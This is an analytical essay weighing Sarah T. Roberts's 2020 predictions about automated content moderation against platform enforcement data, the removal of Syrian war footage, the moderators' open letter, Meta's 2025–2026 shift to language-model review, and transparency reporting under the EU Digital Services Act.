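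Facebook first published an estimate of hate speech's prevalence for the third quarter, putting it at 10 to 11 views in every 10,000. The Jakarta Post's *Facebook offers up first ever estimate of hate speech prevalence* (2020) reported that the company had agreed to disclose the figure after civil rights groups organized an advertising boycott. The large rise in removals had already happened by then, so there was no earlier figure to compare the estimate with. Prevalence fell to 7 or 8 views in every 10,000 in the fourth quarter. On the press call for Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Q4 2021* (2021), which covers the end of 2020 despite its title, Rosen attributed the drop mainly to changes in how the News Feed ranked posts, not to removals.

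### Other reasons the counts moved

Counts like these also move a lot in ordinary times. Better detection doubled the number of drug-sale posts Facebook acted on in the last quarter of 2019, from 4.4 to 8.8 million. Rosen said in May that a few viral memes could raise a figure in one quarter and let it fall in the next. In February 2021 he reported that viral content had inflated the third-quarter figure for child nudity and exploitation, and that from mid-November a fault in the matching system had made Facebook miss some of this material. He didn't say which site the viral content was on, so part of Instagram's apparent recovery in the third quarter may have been a temporary spike.

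People's behavior may have changed too. Abril (2020), in *Hateful posts on Facebook and Instagram soar*, read the hate speech figures as a sign that users were posting more hate speech, while Rosen attributed them largely to better detection. Rosen's explanation accounts for more, since Facebook had named the languages in which it expanded its tools, and the share of hate speech that software found first rose from 89 to 95 percent. But it doesn't rule out Abril's, and people were spending more time on the company's apps that spring.

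Staff shortages remain the most likely cause of the drop in Instagram's self-harm removals. The drop was far larger than usual fluctuations and came when reviewers went home, and Facebook itself blamed the shortages even though this reflected poorly on the company. The rise in hate speech removals is much weaker evidence about the effects of the staffing change, because Facebook had begun expanding its tools before the reviewers went home.

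### Reports that nobody read

These figures are compatible with Roberts's story from May 2020 about the user whose report of abusive hate speech a platform had "deprioritized." Sinders doesn't name the platform. If it was Facebook or Instagram, the user was ignored in the category where removals were rising fastest, but nearly all the extra removals came from software that looked for hate speech on its own, while a report from a user waited for a person.

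Facebook's data allow a rough check on how far it neglected user reports. Users were first to report about 11 percent of the hate speech it acted on in the first quarter and 5.5 percent in the second, or roughly 1.1 million and 1.2 million posts. For bullying, where users report most of what the company removes, the same calculation gives about 1.9 million and 2.1 million. So Facebook acted on about as many user-reported posts as before. But the data don't include how many reports people filed. If they filed many more, Facebook could have acted on the same number of posts and left a much larger share of complaints unread. The Anti-Defamation League, one of the groups behind the boycott, complained in November that Facebook's figures still lacked the context for a full assessment.

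Rosen said in May that Facebook now warned people who filed reports that it could not review them all. Tonei Glavinic of the Dangerous Speech Project, who was reporting hate speech in March, saw a message that there were "fewer people to review reports" because of the outbreak. These notices are relevant to the third claim, that users would notice the decline and discover the workforce. Roberts wrote in Slate that warnings and dialog boxes would make the problems of moderation visible to many more users, and Facebook was now telling users directly that people read their reports. Users also noticed the spam fault. But only people who file reports see a notice on a reporting form, and neither episode shows how many users learned anything about who the moderators were.

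Roberts foresaw some of the under-enforcement, but not where it would be worst. In March she discussed a site full of abuse mainly as the result of a company switching off its moderation software, which she expected no company to do. She also worried that moderators were gone when they were most needed against misinformation, hate speech and racism. By May she was saying that reports were already being neglected. Sinders' article, based on an interview with Roberts, describes a "hierarchy of bad things" in which suicide and violence take priority over other harms. On Instagram, action on self-harm content fell by more than three-quarters despite its place at the top of that hierarchy.

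Gerrard, a researcher at the University of Sheffield writing in the same month, came closer. She argued that platforms were likely to be less safe than before the pandemic and that moderation of mental health content had already declined. Her earlier research had found that people often talk about depression on Instagram through pseudonymous, humorous meme accounts, and she doubted that AI alone could tell when such a post called for urgent help. She also thought the remaining moderators were very unlikely to have time for all the reports.

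### Syrian accounts and conflict footage

Roberts's fourth claim was that footage from conflict zones and political advocacy would be worst affected. A June article in the Taipei Times (2020) gives the fullest account of what happened to Syrian material that spring. Baraa Razzouk, a 21-year-old student journalist in Idlib who filmed protests and bombings, lost more than a dozen videos from YouTube that month. When the Thomson Reuters Foundation asked about his account, YouTube said it had deleted them in error and restored 17. Razzouk had not appealed, so without the reporter's question, YouTube's figures for reversed removals would not have included his case.

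The article also has the only measurement, which comes from Syrian Archive, a group that preserves footage of the war. The group keeps copies of videos that document human rights abuses and runs a monthly script to check whether the originals are still online. Its researcher Jeff Deutch said that the rate of takedowns on YouTube had "roughly doubled" since the start of the year, from 13 to 20 percent, though that is a rise of about half. By May 2020 the group had found more than 350,000 videos missing, up from 200,000 a year earlier.

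These numbers show a real loss, but they don't firmly establish that the staffing change caused it. Both periods began before March, and about ten of the twelve months between the two counts came before the reviewers went home. The script can detect that a video is gone, but the uploader may have deleted it. The script also misses anything a platform removes before the group can copy it, so the true loss could be larger. Alexa Koenig, who runs the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, said algorithms were "grabbing the content before we even see it."

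Syrian Archive could not run its test on Facebook because the company restricted the access it needed, so the evidence there is testimony. Yahya Daoud, a humanitarian worker with the White Helmets rescue group, shared a photograph in May of a woman killed in the 2012 Houla massacre. By the end of the month, he said, Facebook had automatically deleted the account where he had recorded his life since 2011, including the deaths of his mother and his friends. He tried to appeal through the automated complaints system and failed. Other Syrians gathered similar cases under the hashtag "Facebook is fighting the Syrian revolution." Facebook did not respond to the reporter, and the article does not say how many accounts were lost.

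Palestinian activists also complained of bans. The New Arab's *Palestinian activists say there is a Facebook purge against them* reports that some lost their accounts for up to three months over new and old posts about figures such as Ahmed Yassin, a founder of Hamas. The headline links the bans to algorithms replacing sick or absent staff, but the activists suspected that Facebook had changed its algorithm to target criticism of the Israeli occupation. There is little evidence for either explanation.

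The problem was also older than the pandemic. Al Jaloud, Al Khatib and colleagues, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Syrian Archive and WITNESS, had already described how YouTube removed documentation of the wars in Syria, Yemen and Ukraine. By then, TIME reports, software flagged more than 98 percent of what Facebook removed under its extremism rules. People were still involved, since Facebook had moved terrorism, among other subjects, to its full-time employees in March.

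Roberts's example in April was a tool that detects gore but not the reason for showing it. In the second quarter, however, Facebook's action under its rule on violent and graphic content fell sharply, while action under its terrorism rules rose from 6.3 to 8.7 million posts. The half-million restored posts had also been removed under the terrorism rules. If the shift to automation led Facebook to remove Syrians' footage, it probably did so more often because it misclassified them as militants than because the footage was graphic. Facebook didn't publish how many of the restored posts came from war zones, so it is unknown whether conflict footage was affected more than other material.

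## Whether the emergency arrangement became permanent

Roberts had spent a decade documenting how moderation harms the people who do it. On October 1, 2020, Kate O'Neill asked her in The Tech Humanist Show's *Episode 12* (2020) whether she wanted more AI in moderation. Roberts said you might expect someone concerned with workers' welfare to want to "flip that switch" tomorrow. She agreed in theory, but saw "a lot of red flags."

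Her first worry, as in her Slate essay, was that software can't be interviewed. Most of her research had relied on moderators who broke their non-disclosure agreements, and she didn't know how anyone could get an algorithm "to call a journalist." The closest equivalent would be reading the code, which she thought would be much harder to arrange than an interview. Software is easier to audit than people in one respect, since a researcher with access could run ten thousand posts through it and count the errors. But the company controls that access, whereas a moderator can contact a journalist without the company's permission.

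She also expected companies to make the tools stricter than human moderators, and repeated her concern that software would miss the exceptions for cultural expression and for advocacy about conflict zones. YouTube had confirmed part of this in August, when it explained why it had accepted more wrongful removals.

Finally, Roberts said that automation creates more work of the same kind. Somebody has to sort the examples that a machine-learning tool trains on, and she had noticed companies hiring people to do this work, which she called "moderation before the fact." But companies can reuse each decision, so a limited number of human decisions can train a tool that then makes millions more. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) reports that many of the people who helped train today's models look set to lose their jobs.

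### The moderators' letter and the return to offices

On November 18, 2020, more than 200 Facebook workers told Mark Zuckerberg that his attempt to rely more on automation had "failed." Their open letter, organized by the law firm Foxglove, also went to Accenture and CPL, two of the contractors that employed moderators. "Your algorithms cannot spot satire," they wrote, according to Michigan Public's *'Without Our Work, Facebook Is Unusable'*. They said the filter had blocked important speech while risky content such as self-harm stayed up. They thought the software was years away from being good enough and might never be.

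The workers protested because their employers were calling them back to offices during the pandemic. They wanted hazard pay, direct employment by Facebook and as much work from home as possible. Facebook replied that most reviewers were still at home and that its offices did more than health guidance required, while CPL said its employees' work could not be done from home.

The signatories had an obvious interest in being hard to replace, but Facebook's behavior supports them. It had told its own employees in August that they could stay home until July 2021, and it would have had little reason to bring contractors in sooner if software could do their jobs. The signatories' complaint about self-harm content also fits the spring figures for Instagram, although those figures had recovered by the autumn.

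The emergency arrangement didn't simply carry on. YouTube had gone back to using more human reviewers by September 2020, and Facebook still relied on more than 15,000 of them in November. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) takes a different view. In July 2026 it wrote that its own 2020 warning about crisis measures had "proved prescient" and that automation was now a permanent feature of online speech. EFF is right that automation has lasted, but companies were expanding it before the pandemic, and the largest cuts to human review came years afterward, with different technology. The pandemic may have sped up the shift to automation, but it is hard to show that it caused it.

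### Roberts's remarks since 2021

Roberts seems to have said little publicly about automated moderation since 2021, and even less about how her 2020 predictions turned out. Her clearest remarks are from October 31, 2022, in Marketplace's *Under Elon Musk’s leadership, Twitter faces content moderation challenges*. Musk had just taken over Twitter, where Roberts had previously worked on the health research team.

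Roberts repeated her earlier distinction between known material, which software catches well, and symbols, turns of phrase and local meanings, which people often have to judge. The interviewer recalled pandemic posts that platforms had wrongly treated as misinformation while the science was changing. Roberts called this "a great case in point," because the facts could change by the hour and a reviewer had to keep up. She added that some moderators now spent their time checking software's decisions. She called the idea of moderation without people in the near future "totally aspirational," since people also program the tools, test them and label their data.

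That interview took place a month before the release of ChatGPT, and Roberts was describing a program limited to what someone has put into it. Her more recent interviews have covered other subjects. In August 2024 she discussed Musk's political influence in POLITICO's *‘He's flailing right now’*. In UCLA's *Midterms, AI and the battle for digital control*, published on October 28, 2026, she talked about data centers, election misinformation and the legal protection American platforms have. She said that the companies' "ability to restrict or amplify what people see knows no equal." It is unclear what she thinks of the newer models as moderators.

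### Meta's changes in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, decided to remove less content, although Roberts had expected companies to prefer removing too much. Zuckerberg said the company had built complex systems to moderate content, and "the problem with complex systems is, they make mistakes" (PBS's *As Meta drops fact checking critics fear it could pave the way*). Meta ended its fact-checking program and loosened some rules on speech about immigrants, women and transgender people. According to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*, it also set its automated systems to focus on severe violations, such as drugs or terrorism, and left lesser ones alone unless a user reported them.

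The same changes brought in large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text that can check whether a post breaks a given rule. Bernard (2025), in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*, reports that Meta first used them for "a second opinion on some content."

By August 2025 Meta had cut its weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75 percent, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). The announcement doesn't give the number of mistakes or removals, which makes the percentage hard to interpret. A company that removes 1,000 posts a week, 100 of them wrongly, could cut its mistakes by 75 percent by removing only 250, 25 of them wrongly. Fewer people would lose innocent posts, which is a real gain, but the company would be no better at telling innocent posts from violations, because a tenth of its removals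 would still be wrong.

Meta also acknowledged that people on Facebook were seeing more violent and graphic content as a result of its efforts to reduce mistakes, and it took further steps to limit this. In the same announcement, Meta documented 44 decisions between June 2024 and June 2025 to allow a post because it was newsworthy, 20 of them for politicians. This bears on Roberts's example of the bloody video that deserves an exception. Meta's ordinary rules may protect other footage, but it very rarely grants the newsworthiness exception.

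Meta's larger move away from human reviewers came in March 2026, when it announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI systems for enforcement wherever they consistently outperformed its existing methods, and would rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools use large language models, and names Accenture among the firms Meta has paid for human review. Meta said people would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

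The change went faster than "the next few years" suggests. By June, language models had taken over about half of the requests that human reviewers used to handle, and Meta planned to raise this above 90 percent for some types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* attributes these figures to the Financial Times, as well as an estimate that Meta would save billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost was the reason and cites quality instead. Hutchinson's (2026) headline, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, presents the 90 percent as a share of staff, but the plan referred to a share of review work, and only for some types of content.

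Meta cut about 8,000 jobs in the spring, a tenth of its workforce, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026), and some of those laid off worked on platform safety. In November, employees told the Guardian that the remaining moderation staff worked in "skeleton teams." Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the article as describing teams that had lost half or two-thirds of their people. Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, writes that some teams still had two-thirds of theirs, which is probably a misreading.

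Roberts's sixth claim therefore proved correct for Meta, but only after a delay. The company brought its reviewers back after the emergency and, five years later, began replacing them by choice.

### TikTok, X and YouTube

TikTok has also moved toward automated moderation. According to TechSpot's *TikTok lays off hundreds of content moderators, replaces them with AI*, the company cut 500 jobs in Malaysia in 2024, and in July 2025 its Berlin staff went on a one-day strike over plans to replace about 150 people. More layoffs followed that August. TikTok says AI both identifies and removes over 85 percent of the rule-breaking content it takes down. YouTube published no such figure in 2020, though TikTok's doesn't show how many of the removals were wrong.

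X, formerly Twitter, also cut staff, but it enforced its rules less as well. After Musk took over in 2022, it dismantled much of its safety organization and let suspended accounts return. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* cites research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that found slurs against gay men up 58 percent and slurs against transgender people up 62 percent. X sued the center, and a court dismissed the case in March 2024. The increase reflects the company's new policies as much as its loss of moderators, so it is weak evidence of how well the software worked. But it shows that a large platform can choose to tolerate more abuse, which Roberts thought in 2020 that companies would avoid to protect their brands.

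How YouTube divides the work today is less clear, because its public reports have long sorted removed videos by who flagged them first, not by who decided to remove them.

### Do current models read context better?

There are good reasons to think the emergency arrangement became permanent. When a company changed a rule in 2020, its classifiers usually needed new training examples. With a language model, the company can edit the written rule and supply it with the post and the conversation around it. Roberts said in 2018 that AI wasn't ready for rules that change from week to week, which was reasonable then but doesn't fit current models nearly as well. Their training text also covers slang, satire and local politics, including in places where a platform has no staff who understand the situation.

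Meta's tests also found that language models make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10 percent more actual violations. Meta says the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and cut the error rate by more than 60 percent. Adjusting a threshold can't produce both improvements, so the systems must have become better at telling violations from innocent posts. They also work in the languages of 98 percent of people online, while Meta's earlier tools covered about 80 languages.

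These results are strong evidence against Roberts's first claim as applied to today's technology. She compared software with a human who would spot the exception, but the alternative is often a contractor who has a few seconds per post. On Meta's average figures, that contractor now makes more mistakes than the model.

But a model that makes fewer mistakes on average can still make more in some languages. Suppose human reviewers are equally reliable on all posts, and a model makes a quarter fewer mistakes than they do on nine posts in ten but twice as many on the tenth. Overall, it would still make about 13 percent fewer mistakes. If the tenth post is usually in Arabic or Kiswahili, speakers of those languages are worse off. Meta's 13 percent figure has no breakdown by language or type of content. The company gave the same figure in June and in November, when it described the figure as the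 result of its "latest tests."

Meta employees have complained about these cases. According to Dupré, they told the Guardian that the systems handled nuance poorly, particularly outside English, and often removed posts they shouldn't have. In June, heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* had already reported internal criticism that the models blocked or hid harmless posts and that Meta was introducing them too quickly. Some of Meta's models were trained on human reviewers' past decisions on appeals, so they may have learned those reviewers' mistakes.

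The employees' accounts don't give an error rate, and people whose colleagues have just lost their jobs are not neutral. The accounts also mix the model's mistakes with the effects of a staff shortage. One employee said it had become much harder to reach anyone who could fix a wrong decision, but a shortage of staff would cause that even if the model were excellent.

EFF offers broader evidence on languages, citing a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. The report found that labeled data in Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili was inconsistent and biased, partly because companies had hired too few annotators who spoke the languages. A model trained or tested on such data could look more accurate than it is. EFF's most striking figure comes from leaked Meta documents, in which the company's terrorism detection wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77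 percent of the time. This is much weaker evidence about the present because it describes the older classifiers.

The newer models probably interpret context much better than the software of 2020 did, and better than a hurried reviewer does in many categories. The case for this is weakest for smaller languages and conflict footage, the areas that worried Roberts most.

### What outsiders can check

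In April 2020, Roberts wanted a public debate before automation became normal practice. At Meta, roughly the opposite happened. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, announced in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* on October 1, 2026, that it was researching how companies should use language models for moderation. By then, Meta had been handing its reviewers' work to language models for months.

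European law has given outsiders more information than they had in 2020. The Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023, requires a platform to tell users why it removed their post and whether it used automation to find the post or to decide on it. The platform must also send these explanations, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. Twice a year, the largest platforms must report what they use automation for, with indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate for each official EU language, and how many moderators they have for each language. They also can't settle users' complaints by automated means alone, which limits how far they can remove people from moderation in Europe.

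This is much more than Roberts had reason to expect when she called the tools a black box, but it has been difficult to use. In *The Digital Services Act's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) analyzed 353 million records that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, and compared them with the companies' own reports. They found that a remarkable share of the data was inconsistent and that X had the most inconsistencies. The Commission has since introduced a standard template for the companies' reports, which should make comparisons easier.

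Deciding what counts as an error is a harder problem, and a template cannot solve it. One company might count the decisions it reversed on appeal while another has staff check a random sample, and the two could report very different error rates for equally bad software. The public database also omits the posts themselves, so a researcher can count automated removals but can't check whether any of them was right.

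Since October 2025, researchers approved by the authorities have been able to request internal data from the largest platforms under the same law. If companies hand over the removed posts along with the decisions, researchers could eventually run the kind of test Roberts thought nearly impossible. For now, much of what the public knows about Meta's new system comes from employees who talked to reporters, as moderators once talked to Roberts.
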